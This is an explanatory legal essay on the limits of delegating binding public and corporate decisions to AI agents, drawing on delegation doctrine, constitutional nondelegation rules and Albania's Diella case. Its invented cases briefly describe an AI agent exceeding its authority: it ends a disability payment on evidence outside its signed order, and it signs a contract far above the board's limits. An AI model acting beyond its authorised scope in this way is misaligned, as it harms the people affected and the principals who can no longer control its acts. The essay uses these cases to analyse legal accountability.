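# Legal limits on giving AI agents the power to make binding decisions

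## What it means to hand a binding decision to an AI agent

The law gives certain powers to public officials and company directors. A statute may let the head of a benefits agency end a disability payment, and company law lets a board of directors commit the company to a contract. Legal limits on delegation determine how far the holder of such a power may let someone else use it. These limits are now relevant to AI agents, which are software that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Some of those steps can change what other people owe or are owed.

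The rules come from bodies of law that developed separately. Administrative and constitutional law govern public bodies; data protection law and scattered automation statutes cover automated decisions; company law governs boards; and agency law determines when one party's acts bind another. In agency law, an "agent" is a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal. An AI agent is software and is not necessarily an agent in that sense.

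### Advice, decision and execution

A binding decision changes someone's legal rights or duties without a further act by anyone else. A caseworker's memo recommending that a payment end is only advice, because the recipient keeps the entitlement until someone with the power to end it acts on the memo. The clerk who later stops the bank transfers is carrying out a decision already made. The binding decision comes between them, at the step that would change someone's legal position even if everyone then stopped work. A decision that can be appealed is still binding, because the payment ends if the recipient does nothing.

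Some steps are harder to classify. A fraud flag that suspends a payment while an officer reviews the file is binding for as long as the suspension lasts, whatever the agency calls it. Software that applies a statutory formula may only carry out the legislature's decision, but if it also chooses which income counts, it is making a decision itself. An offer to a supplier does not by itself bind a company, but the supplier can bind the company by accepting the offer before the company withdraws it.

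AI agents add a practical difficulty because they work through long chains of tasks. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, point out that any single step may look minor while the whole chain affects a person's job, credit or legal position. When several agents pass work along, a later one may treat an earlier one's error as fact and act on it irreversibly before any person has reviewed the chain. The binding step may therefore come in the middle of a workflow, well before the point where the organisation's chart shows a decision.

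### Two invented cases and four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a statute lets the director of a benefits agency end a disability payment when "satisfied" that the recipient is able to work, and has no provision on software. The agency pays 200,000 people and has too few caseworkers, so the director wants to license an AI agent from a private vendor. The agent would collect medical and earnings records, write to recipients with questions, weigh the replies and end payments. Once the agent is in use, one recipient, a former warehouse worker with a back injury, gets a letter announcing that the payments will stop in 30 days, though nobody at the agency has read the file.

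The other invented case involves a manufacturer whose board wants an AI agent to negotiate and sign supply contracts. A board resolution limits the agent to contracts worth up to $500,000 and lasting no more than a year. Suppliers deal with the agent through the purchasing department's email address and never see the resolution. Months later, the agent agrees to buy $4 million of steel over three years. The price of steel then falls, and the supplier insists that the manufacturer honor the contract.

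Either organisation could have given the software a smaller part. There are four basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | Benefits agency | Manufacturer | What makes the result binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent advises | It summarises the file; an official decides | It compares suppliers; a buyer negotiates and signs | A person's own decision |
| It proposes and a person signs | It drafts the letter ending the payment; an official approves it | It negotiates the terms; a manager signs | A person's signature |
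| It acts unless a person stops it | The payment ends after ten days unless an official objects | The contract takes effect at midnight unless a manager cancels | The passing of time |
| It acts alone | It ends the payment and sends the letter | It signs | The AI agent's own step |

On paper, the important line is between the second row and the third. In the first two rows, nothing happens to the warehouse worker until a person acts, whereas from the third row down, the payment ends without anyone at the agency having to act. The line is less firm in practice, because an official who signs several hundred drafts a day may contribute very little to any of them, and the signature is often not enough in law to make the decision a human one. An automated decision, in the usual legal sense, is one that a machine produces with no meaningful human involvement, so a proposal that an official merely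 signs can qualify. Human review requires a person to examine the machine's proposed or completed decision and to have the power to change it.

Many current uses fall in the first row. According to Chourasia's *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty* (2026), the "board bot" that Lloyds Banking Group adopted in April 2026 prepares agendas and reviews confidential papers but has no vote.

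### Why a delegate may not delegate

Under an old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate may not delegate"), someone who holds a power on another's behalf should use it personally unless the giver has allowed otherwise. In public law, delegation primarily means a legislature's grant of power to an agency. The maxim is aimed at subdelegation, in which the official or body that received the power passes it on.

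The reason is that the giver chose who would hold the power. A legislature picks a particular official, or at least a particular office, and shareholders elect particular directors. They may have relied on the holder's training or independence, or on the procedures that bind the office. They also know whom to question when something goes wrong, whom to remove, and whom to sue. If the holder passes the power to someone else without telling them, they lose that choice.

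The maxim has never been absolute. Courts treat it as a presumption that the wording or clear purpose of a grant of power can override, because legislatures know when they write statutes that no agency head could personally decide 200,000 cases.

Delegation is also useful, which is why legislatures do so much of it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes administrative law as a response to two problems that arise when a legislature hands power to an expert agency. The agency knows more about its field than the bodies supervising it, and its aims may drift from the purpose for which it received the power. The law limits what the legislature may hand over and requires procedures, such as giving reasons, that a court can check even when it cannot judge the merits of a decision. Caputo thinks similar limits could govern delegation to AI systems.

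It is debatable how well the old reasons apply to software. Caputo notes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people are, and that better methods for examining AI systems could one day reveal more about why a system acted than anyone can learn about a human official's reasons. An agency can switch off an AI agent, but a court cannot order the agent to pay damages, and the legislature did not choose it. Caputo also says the law requires agencies to give their true reasons for an action, not a plausible justification written afterwards, so a fluent explanation from an AI agent would not be enough on its own.

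### Software without legal personality

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties in its own name, such as by owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Companies qualify as well as human beings, so a legal person doesn't need a body or a mind. Legislatures gave companies this status, together with registers, assets and directors through which others can enforce a company's duties. AI agents are not legal persons in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union or Australia.

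Someone else must therefore answer for what an AI agent does. Attribution is the legal rule by which an act of a person or machine counts as the act of an agency or company. When a vending machine sells a drink, for example, the law treats the operator as the seller and does not require the machine's consent.

Attribution works less comfortably once the machine exercises judgment, and "delegation to AI" is an awkward legal category for this reason. Delegation normally has a person at each end, one giving authority and another accepting it and answering for its use. With software at the receiving end, lawyers can describe the warehouse worker's case in at least three ways:

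- The director made the decision and used the AI agent as a tool, much as an official uses a calculator. The maxim then never comes into play, but it is strange to call the director "satisfied" about a file that no person opened.
- The director gave the power to something that cannot hold it. In that case nobody with the power has used it, and the letter may have no legal effect.
- The power went, in substance, to the people who configured the software, including the vendor's engineers. The legislature did not choose them, and the worker does not know who they are.

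Artzt and deVadoss argue that the law should focus less on whether a person is nominally involved in the process and more on who delegated authority to the system, and should attach legal duties to that choice. This is a sensible way to find someone to hold liable, but it does not settle whether the director was entitled to delegate the decision. That question may matter more to the warehouse worker, because if the delegation was unlawful, the payment may never have validly ended.

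### Diella: a title and a legal power

Albania has tested the difference between calling software an office-holder and giving it an office. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, previously a digital assistant on the government's e-Albania portal, as a cabinet minister. According to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*, its task was to oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

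The legal texts were more limited. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama as prime minister, and its second article gave him, in the English wording published by AI World, "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning of the Virtual Minister". The president's office described this as a specific function assigned to the prime minister, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*. CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reported that Begaj did not call Diella's role a ministerial post when journalists asked whether the arrangement violated the constitution.

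A second decree appointed the cabinet three days later. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that Diella was not among its 16 members, and read Article 100 of the constitution as requiring every member to be a natural person, meaning a human. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real part in any decision.

The decree authorised Prime Minister Rama to set up and run Diella, and he answers for it. Nothing in the reported wording lets Diella award a contract. A critic quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* had objected that a politician takes responsibility, whereas people would assume the machine was perfect and feel unable to go against it. Making Rama responsible addresses the first part of that objection but does little to help a losing bidder challenge a score.

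Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court. They argued that the president had no basis in the constitution or statute for creating a new ministerial structure or for giving the prime minister a responsibility. The Court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. In the announcement printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), the judges stated that the use of a technological tool cannot create, widen, transfer or replace public powers. They also found that the Court could not review the decrees by any of the possible routes. The contested provisions affected the prime minister individually and laid down no general rule. The members of parliament were not parties to a dispute between branches of government, and there was no actual constitutional office-holder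 whose eligibility the Court could examine.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. The Court described Diella as a program without legal capacity or rights of its own, according to passages quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). It treated Diella as an instrument for processing procurement data, not as a minister or a ministry in the legal sense. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional. The decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). Because the majority held that it could not review the decrees, the ruling is better authority on what Diella is than on whether the president was entitled to issue them.

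On 17 November 2026, after the ruling, Kalemi (2026) still called Diella "minister" in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, a report for the public broadcaster. The government's account of its new procurement model, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, describes what Diella may do. Rama said that construction of a new electronic system was ready to begin. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending ceilings and the evaluation of bids. According to the same page, humans will still make the decisions. That would put Diella in the first or second of the four arrangements, provided that the officials who award contracts do more than confirm its evaluations.

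### The order of the questions

Both invented cases involve a real legal power, and the first questions are factual: who held the power, what they handed over, and what the AI agent acted on. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for new legal infrastructure, warns that current policies assume someone can identify these facts at the time of the act, but that without such infrastructure they may emerge only afterwards, if at all. Once the facts are known, a lawyer could take the legal questions in this order. The first six arise mainly for the benefits agency, though data protection law can also raise the fourth, fifth and sixth for a company.

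1. May the official who holds the power pass it to someone, or something, else?
2. In the United States, does the Constitution restrict who may hold it, a private vendor for example?
3. If no person made up their mind, does a decision exist in law?
4. Does a statute let a machine decide, or require a person to do so?
5. Can the person affected demand a hearing, reasons or a human decision-maker?
6. Where a person approves the AI agent's work, is the approval real or a formality?
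7. Does company law require the board to keep this decision for itself?
8. Does the AI agent's act bind the company, even when it exceeds the limits the board set?
9. Could a company go further and have an AI agent as its manager, the subject of a draft bill in Delaware?
10. Where existing law leaves nobody answerable, which of the proposed reforms would change that?

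## Whether an official may pass a legal power to someone or something else

Whether an official may pass on a legal power depends first on the statute that creates the power and on whom it names to use it. Some statutes name an office ("the Secretary"), others name a body ("the Commission"), and a few require the office-holder to act personally. A separate section of the same Act may list who else can use the power. The invented benefits statute names the director and has no such section. Courts fill a gap like this with presumptions about what the legislature intended, and these presumptions differ between countries.

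Small differences in a statute's wording can affect whether an official may pass on a power. In *Batterton v. Francis* (1977), a federal benefits programme required unemployment to be "determined in accordance with standards prescribed by the Secretary" of health, education and welfare. The Secretary let each state choose whether to exclude fathers who were out of work because of a labour dispute, and the US Supreme Court upheld the arrangement. Stephenson (2021), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, suggests that such wording leaves more room for other people's decisions than a statute that tells an agency to determine something itself. The benefits statute that requires the director to be "satisfied" is closer to the second kind, because it assigns the judgement to the director.

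### Subordinates and outsiders in the United States

For federal agencies, the leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of the established local telephone companies' networks must be shared with new competitors, and to consider whether a lack of access would "impair" a competitor's service. The FCC provisionally found impairment nationwide for the switches that serve homes and small businesses, then let state regulators make exceptions after studying their own markets. It argued that the statute did not forbid this and that the states knew local conditions better.

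The court struck the scheme down. Federal officials may pass deciding power to subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise, but they may pass it to outsiders only if there is affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The rule for outsiders applied even though these were state governments rather than private firms. The court also refused to defer to the FCC's reading of the Act, which was silent on the question. An agency would have an even weaker argument today, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

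The D.C. Circuit gave two reasons for treating outsiders differently from subordinates. The agency clearly remains responsible for a subordinate's decision, but the public may not know whom to blame for an outsider's. Outsiders are also more likely to pursue aims that differ from those of the agency and the statute.

An agency may still make an outsider's approval a condition of its own, if the two decisions are reasonably connected. For example, the superintendent of the Fire Island seashore could require drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town. An agency may also use outsiders to gather facts, as when a federal certifying agency hired a private contractor to survey treatment centres but made the final decision itself. It may take advice too, but it may not "rubber-stamp" the adviser's decision.

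The court rejected the FCC's description of the state regulators as fact-finders. The regulators chose how to define each market and applied a general standard to its circumstances, which amounted to making decisions. FCC oversight was also uncertain. A company that lost before a state regulator could ask the FCC for a ruling, but had no assurance of when, or even whether, it would get one.

Stephenson, who was clerking for the judge who wrote the opinion when the court decided the case, thinks the FCC might have succeeded if it had made the modest change of having state regulators send it reports and recommendations. Even if the FCC had accepted most of them, it would have made an explicit decision in every case that the losing side could challenge. He also acknowledges that the opinion gives little guidance on when reliance becomes rubber-stamping, and that it gives almost no weight to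 expertise. An agency may therefore have to make a decision itself even if someone else would make it more accurately. Stephenson thinks this is justified to stop agencies from handing off their responsibilities too readily.

### Why officials pass powers on

Subdelegation is routine within agencies. In *Subdelegating Powers*, Nou (2017) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency once counted more than 500 of its own subdelegations, and that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) act under more than 376 rules granting them the commission's authority. Such grants usually include signature authority, which lets the subordinate sign off on an action without a superior's review.

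Officials delegate partly because they lack time. Nou adds that staff have more reason to investigate thoroughly if they know that their superiors won't overturn the result. When SEC chairman Christopher Cox reviewed each use of the commission's subpoena power, several enforcement lawyers said the process discouraged staff from developing cases. In 2009 his successor, Mary Schapiro, passed the power to the enforcement director, who passed it on to senior staff. The number of formal investigation orders nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012.

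Only part of this reasoning applies to AI agents. Checking an AI agent's work takes staff time, just as checking a caseworker's does, so a director with 200,000 recipients has an incentive to stop checking. But there is no reason to think software will read a medical file more carefully because its decision is final. The director could keep the final decision without discouraging anyone, and the main argument for giving it up is that doing so would save staff time.

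### Carltona and the minister's officials

British law reaches a similar result for government departments through different reasoning. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the requisition of its factory, arguing that an official, not the minister, had considered the matter. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition because ministers have far more functions than they could perform personally, and they answer to Parliament for what their officials do.

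Under the Carltona principle, a civil servant's decision is legally the minister's own. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, stresses that the official acts as the minister's "alter ego" and not as a delegate, so the usual requirements for supervising a delegate do not apply. Parpworth (2020), in *Held to account*, more loosely calls it an "implied delegation" to a subordinate. The label makes little difference when the subordinate is a person, but it could matter for software, because an alter ego has to stand in for the minister's own mind, while a delegate only has to be able to receive a power.

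A statute can displace the principle. Parpworth discusses the case of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, whom the British government detained in Northern Ireland in 1973 under a junior minister's order. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the statute required the Secretary of State to consider the matter personally. The detention was therefore unlawful, and the Court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape from it.

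Daly's *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* explains that Australia also follows Carltona, subject to the same exception. Daly discusses *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), which concerned a power to intervene in migration cases that the minister had to use personally. The minister had instructed officials to refer only cases with unique or exceptional circumstances and to close the rest themselves. The High Court of Australia held that officials who closed cases on this basis had exceeded their power, because they were making a judgment that belonged to the minister. An AI agent that only screens cases could raise the same problem, because it may be using part of the minister's power when it decides which cases the minister never sees.

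Carltona also rarely applies to public bodies outside ministerial departments. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board had given its disciplinary power to the port manager, who suspended a group of dockers. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions were void because the board could not hand over that power.

British law is as strict as American law about letting officials give decisions to outsiders, and sometimes stricter. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Sales (2025) lists several forms of improper delegation, including giving a decision to a third party with no legal authority and letting an adviser dictate the result. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), one of the cases he cites, the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to quarry certain farmland unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection.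 The court held that the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An American agency might have defended a similar policy as a reasonable condition.

### A tool, a subordinate or an outsider

Judges developed these rules for people and institutions. To apply them to an AI agent, a lawyer has to decide whether the agent is more like a tool the official uses, a member of the official's staff, or someone outside the organisation.

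If the AI agent is a tool, the director has not passed on any power. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, take a similar view. They find no intrinsic barrier to automation in American administrative law, even where software fully replaces human judgment, and they compare automation with the flawed human decisions it would replace. Disability benefit decisions, for instance, already differ markedly from one official to another. They also argue that operators define an algorithm's objectives, and that machine learning requires those objectives to be mathematically precise.

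Precision is a weaker defence for an AI agent that works from instructions in ordinary language. Suppose the director instructs it to end payments whenever the evidence shows that the recipient can work. The director has done little more than repeat the statute, and the AI agent must decide what counts as evidence and how much is enough. The FCC did much the same when it gave state regulators a general standard and left them to apply it. The view that the AI agent is a tool is much stronger if the director has already made the real choice, for example by adopting a rule that software can apply without judgment.

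Such a rule can create a different problem, because British public bodies may adopt policies but may not apply them so rigidly that they refuse to listen to someone with an unusual case. Sales therefore suggests that some discretionary powers may be unsuitable for systems that operate without oversight by the person who holds the power. When a person takes an active part and uses AI as an aid, he thinks legal power may not be a significant issue. Once people stop taking part in individual cases, the nature of the decision may have changed, and the public body has to ask whether it has the power to decide in this way.

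Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State*, raise a broader problem for the tool view. Legislatures give agencies great power because agencies can respond expertly and nimbly to changing conditions. But legal challenges over disability benefits and other rights have revealed "bizarre and unintelligible outcomes" from agencies' software. An official who can't explain what a tool did contributes little of the expertise for which the legislature chose the agency.

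Treating the AI agent as a subordinate would avoid some of this strain, because it allows for the software's judgment while keeping the official responsible for the result. Caputo's proposal to govern delegation to AI systems with limits like those on agencies comes close to this view, since it assumes that an AI system can receive delegated authority. Carltona also offers some support. If the principle rests on the minister's duty to answer to Parliament, the minister can answer for a machine as readily as for a clerk.

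The obstacle is that subordinates in these cases are people or agencies with their own duties. The American presumption covers a "subordinate federal officer or agency", and software is neither. A civil servant can also object to an instruction, and a minister can question and discipline one who decides badly. Sales warns against assuming that Carltona applies to automated systems. He is just as cautious about statutes that expressly permit delegation. Parliament often passed them without machines in mind, so authority to delegate to a human decision-maker does not necessarily cover a machine.

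British scholars disagree more about what to make of the old rules than about this uncertainty. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler argues that the non-delegation principle, which was meant to keep discretion with the proper decision-maker, now allows a great deal of delegation. On that account, a court could easily extend it to machines. But Butler treats this permissiveness as a reason to ask whether the doctrine is still fit for purpose, which seems the better inference. Carltona excuses ministers from supervising each decision because officials can exercise judgment in their place, so it would be odd to rely on it when nobody exercises judgment.

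The outsider view focuses on the vendor rather than the software. Its legal consequence is the clearest, because the D.C. Circuit would require affirmative evidence that Congress allowed an outside body to decide. Whether the vendor counts as the decision-maker depends largely on what it controls. The vendor resembles the maker of a calculator if the agency sets the criteria, tests each version and can refuse updates. But if the vendor writes instructions that the agency cannot see and changes the model at will, its engineers may be setting the agency's policy. For example, an update could lead the AI agent to treat an unanswered letter as a sign of recovery, and payments would then end under a rule that no official had adopted.

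Control over an AI system is often divided among several organizations. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a healthcare provider that uses a diagnostic system built by several companies. The provider can stop using the system but may have had little say in its design, while a company that prepared the training data may have had considerable influence without dealing with patients. The paper uses the example to discuss liability for harm, but a public agency that buys an AI agent would be in a similar position. Trade secrets can also prevent the agency from learning how the system works.

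Coglianese and Lai are less worried about vendors. They argue that the private nondelegation rule, the American constitutional limit on giving public deciding power to private parties, should not be an obstacle if operators set the objectives under active public oversight. Whether an agency may subdelegate to a vendor then depends mostly on that oversight, which is missing if the agency cannot say what objectives the vendor has set.

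None of the three labels (tool, outsider or subordinate) fits every AI agent, and a system can change category when its settings change, so it makes more sense to classify each choice than the whole product. When the AI agent ends a payment, someone has chosen the standard, someone or something has judged the evidence, and someone has decided that no person needed to review the case. If the director or an authorised caseworker made the choices that the statute reserves for the director, the software was a tool. If the vendor made them, the agency faces the problem of having passed power to an outsider. If the AI agent made them, the agency is relying on the view that software can act as a subordinate, which no established rule clearly supports.

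### The Law Commission's project

In September 2025, Britain's Law Commission announced a project on automated decision-making by public bodies in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). The programme says it is "unanswered" whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to perform a particular statutory function. The Commission plans first to identify the significant systems across government and the legal barriers they face, then to turn to general solutions and work with individual departments. The result could be an overarching legal framework, separate reforms for particular departments or a guide to good practice. New Zealand's justice minister has also asked for a review, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

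Court rulings have not filled the gap. Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* warns that a lack of judicial scrutiny could let unlawful practices develop. It reports that the charity's register had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in British administrative decision-making as of 2025. Many of those tools only assist officials, so the number doesn't show how often software makes the binding decision.

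### How a faulty authorisation comes to light

A dispute over authority often begins when someone asks to see the document that grants it. Nou notes that in the United States, the FCC publishes hundreds of subdelegations in the federal regulations, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission keeps its own in internal documents. An agency that has bought an AI agent may have only a procurement contract, which authorises the agency to pay the vendor but doesn't authorise anyone to end a disability payment. A British department may have even less in writing, because the Carltona principle requires no formal delegation. If the principle doesn't cover software, the department will have no written authority to rely on.

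Sometimes a document exists but the wrong official signed it. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), federal law allowed only the Attorney General, or an assistant attorney general whom the Attorney General had specially designated, to authorise applications for wiretaps. The Attorney General's executive assistant had approved one, and the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use the resulting evidence. Agencies could easily make this mistake with AI agents, because a chief information officer often approves new software. Officials can't pass on a power they don't hold, and a chief information officer may have full authority over computer systems but none over disability payments.

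The last possibility is that the AI agent goes beyond a valid authorisation. Suppose the director signs an order allowing it to end payments only for recipients who have reported earnings above a fixed limit for six months. The AI agent also has access to medical records, and it ends the warehouse worker's payment because a clinic note mentions lifting boxes. The order does not cover that decision, even if the software's settings permitted it. IT staff may grant technical access without knowing the limits of the AI agent's legal authority. To find out what happened, the agency would need the signed order, the instructions the AI agent was following, the version in use that day and a record of its steps.

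An agency cannot always repair these faults by having the right official sign later. The director can read the file and make a new decision, but the new decision does not necessarily justify the weeks in which the recipient went unpaid. Adams's case shows how long such a defect can last, since the Supreme Court ruled on the order 47 years after the junior minister made it.

### Applying the rules to the benefits agency

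If the invented agency is a US federal agency, the director can let caseworkers end payments, because nothing in the statute suggests that Congress wanted the director to read every file. The AI agent can gather facts by collecting records and questioning recipients, and it can give advice by recommending a result. The legal problem arises when it weighs the replies and ends the payment itself.

On the facts so far, nobody at the agency opened the warehouse worker's file, and no rule that the director adopted settles whether a person with a back injury can work, so the director would struggle to show that the software was only a tool. The presumption that officials may delegate to subordinates does not clearly cover software, and if the vendor controls how the software weighs evidence, the presumption against delegating to outsiders applies. The termination was therefore probably unlawful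 unless another statute authorises automation. This conclusion is inferred from a case about telephone regulation, and a state agency would face its own state's law. Still, the D.C. Circuit's objection to the FCC's scheme applies with some force, because the agency handed over the application of a general standard and did not arrange to review the results.

In Britain, if the statute had named the Secretary of State instead of the director, a caseworker's decision would count as the Secretary's own. Whether the head of a separate agency can rely on the same principle depends on the statute that created the office. Sales and the Law Commission leave open the further question raised by using an AI agent, so the director could not safely assume that a decision by either a caseworker or an AI agent would be lawful.

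Under either system, it is safer for the director to sign an order naming the grade of caseworker who may end payments, and for the agency to limit the AI agent's access so that it can prepare a termination but not carry it out. These steps would not solve the shortage of caseworkers. The worker can ask the agency for the order under which the payment ended and the name of the official who decided to end it.

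## Limits the United States Constitution places on who holds public power

Congress could try to solve the director's problem by amending the benefits statute so that an AI agent may end payments. The amendment would have to comply with the Constitution, which requires Congress to guide anyone it gives power to, bars private parties from making the final decision, and requires a proper appointment for anyone who exercises significant federal authority. These limits apply to the federal government, so the benefits agency is treated here as federal. The Supreme Court developed them in disputes over matters such as coal prices, telephone subsidies and patents. None of the rulings below involved software, so they can be applied to an AI agent only by analogy.

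### The intelligible principle

Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and Congress may not pass it on. But Congress may leave an agency some discretion in carrying out a statute if it supplies an "intelligible principle", a phrase from a 1928 Supreme Court tariff case. The statute must make clear what general policy the agency has to pursue and where its authority ends. Courts have applied this rule leniently, accepting instructions to act in the "public interest" and to set "fair and equitable" prices. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for breaking it only a couple of times, all in the 1930s.

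The Supreme Court left the test unchanged in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A 1996 statute makes telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for groups such as poor and rural customers. The statute doesn't cap the total, and the challengers wanted a numerical limit. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the statute limited the FCC enough without one. It requires "sufficient" contributions, which stops the FCC from collecting less or more than the programmes need, and it describes who may benefit and from what services. The Court added that a numerical limit could be so high that it left an agency with boundless power. In June 2026 the Court turned down a refrigerants company's petition that would have let it modify or replace the test, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*.

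The benefits statute would pass easily because "able to work" is far narrower than "the public interest". The remaining question is whether it matters who or what receives the power.

### An algorithm's objective as the principle

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) think it would be constitutional to delegate government power to machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and uses them to make forecasts or choices. They acknowledge that the law has always assumed that delegated power goes to a human, usually a federal officer and occasionally a private person. They hold this view even though courts, if they dislike delegation to private people, might be expected to dislike delegation to a machine even more.

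They start with the objective function, a mathematical statement of what an algorithm should maximise or minimise. An algorithm that forecasts recovery from injury might minimise its errors while counting a wrongly ended payment as five times worse than a wrongly continued one. Someone has to specify this function before the algorithm can run. They argue that if a goal as vague as the public interest satisfies the Constitution, a goal precise enough to state mathematically must satisfy it too. They also expect that a Congress which knowingly authorised machine decisions would state its aims more carefully than usual.

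They give three reasons why courts would be unlikely to treat a machine like a private party:

- Private parties pursue their own interests, while an algorithm pursues the objective that officials give it.
- Officials keep ultimate control because they specify the algorithm and can reject its output, alter it or switch it off.
- An algorithm is a measurement tool, and courts let agencies rely on those.

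The last reason draws on *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), in which a federal appeals court let the FCC use a private company's measurements of local radio markets when it limited station ownership. The FCC still decided whether a given combination of stations served the public interest. Similarly, an official who uses a thermometer to find the best temperature for storing fish does not delegate any power to it. Coglianese and Lehr extend the comparison to a system that issues rules automatically, so fast that officials can correct it only afterwards, although they accept that some circumstances may call for more than that.

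Coglianese and Lehr reach the same conclusion about an agency head who adopts an algorithm without express permission from Congress, because the head can override the algorithm just as they can override a subordinate. This part of their argument is weaker now because it relied partly on the deference that courts then gave to agencies' readings of statutes, which the Supreme Court has since ended. They also concede that judges might be particularly averse to automated rulemaking.

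### Instructions in plain language

An AI agent built on a language model also has objective functions, but its developer used them to train the model, first to predict text and then to produce responses that scored well on various measures. Nobody at the benefits agency chose those measures, and none of them defines the ability to work. The agency contributes only an instruction in ordinary language, so using the software no longer guarantees that officials have made the important choices.

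Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion on the intelligible principle probably holds anyway, for a simpler reason. The test concerns what Congress wrote, which is the same whether a caseworker or an AI agent applies it. Caseworkers also receive open-ended instructions and decide the details themselves. To win on this ground, the warehouse worker would have to persuade a court that only humans may receive discretion under a statute, and Coglianese and Lehr found no ruling that had directly considered that objection.

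Their reasons for distinguishing machines from private parties are weaker. Even if the software has no interests of its own, its vendor does, and a contract that pays for each closed file gives the vendor reason to tune the AI agent to close files quickly. The director's ability to switch the system off is little help to someone whose payment ended overnight. The comparison with a thermometer is weakest of all, because the radio company measured the market and the FCC made the decision, whereas an AI agent that ends payments both measures and decides. An AI agent that only calculated each recipient's average monthly earnings would be much closer to the radio case.

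The agency could partly make up for this by writing detailed rules on what counts as work, what to do about an unanswered letter and which conflicts in the evidence go to a person. It could then test the AI agent on old files for which officials already know the right answer. Officials would have set the agent's objective, although it would still not be mathematical.

### Private parties may advise but not decide

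The private nondelegation rule goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with mine workers, and the resulting agreements bound the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people who held the power could have interests opposed to those of the businesses they regulated.

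Congress rewrote the statute so that boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this version because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

The vendor of an AI agent does not compete with the warehouse worker, so the Court's concern about rivals applies only loosely. But the rule now extends beyond rivals. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes it as a ban on giving unsupervised governmental authority to any private actor.

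*Consumers' Research* was about how much supervision is enough. The FCC uses a private non-profit company to help run its subsidy fund. Each quarter, the company estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the revenue that carriers expect to earn. The FCC uses these figures to set the share of revenue that each carrier must pay, which was 25.2 percent in the first quarter of 2022. The challengers argued that the FCC approved the company's figures so automatically that the company was really in charge.

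The Supreme Court held that requiring FCC approval before the company's figures could take effect was sufficient, "regardless of how freely given" that approval was, so the approval rate was not the relevant legal question. The Court also noted that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because the company may have settled disagreements with the FCC informally before submitting its figures, or its task may be so narrow that there is little to disagree about.

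### Approving an AI agent's work in bulk

Suppose a vendor's AI agent drafts 400 termination letters a day, and an official approves the whole batch with one click. If no letter can go out before the click, the arrangement seems to satisfy the private nondelegation rule, even if the official has never rejected a draft. Reviewers often approve a machine's proposals without checking them, but under *Consumers' Research* that may not matter to this particular rule.

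An agency should be cautious about relying on *Consumers' Research*, because the company in that case had very little discretion. It only did arithmetic on the revenue side. On the expense side, it followed FCC rules that fixed who was eligible and how to calculate each subsidy, and it had to ask the FCC if a rule was unclear. An AI agent that decides which of two doctors to believe is settling the kind of question the company had to send to the FCC. A court could therefore limit the passage about freely given approval to narrow assignments. It could also decline to, because the opinion relied on *Sunshine Anthracite*, where the coal boards had proposed actual prices.

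The FCC also has far more control over the company than most agencies have over a software vendor. It appoints the company's board and approves its budget, and anyone harmed by the company's actions can ask the FCC to review the matter from scratch. A vendor that sells the same AI agent to dozens of customers would probably not accept such terms.

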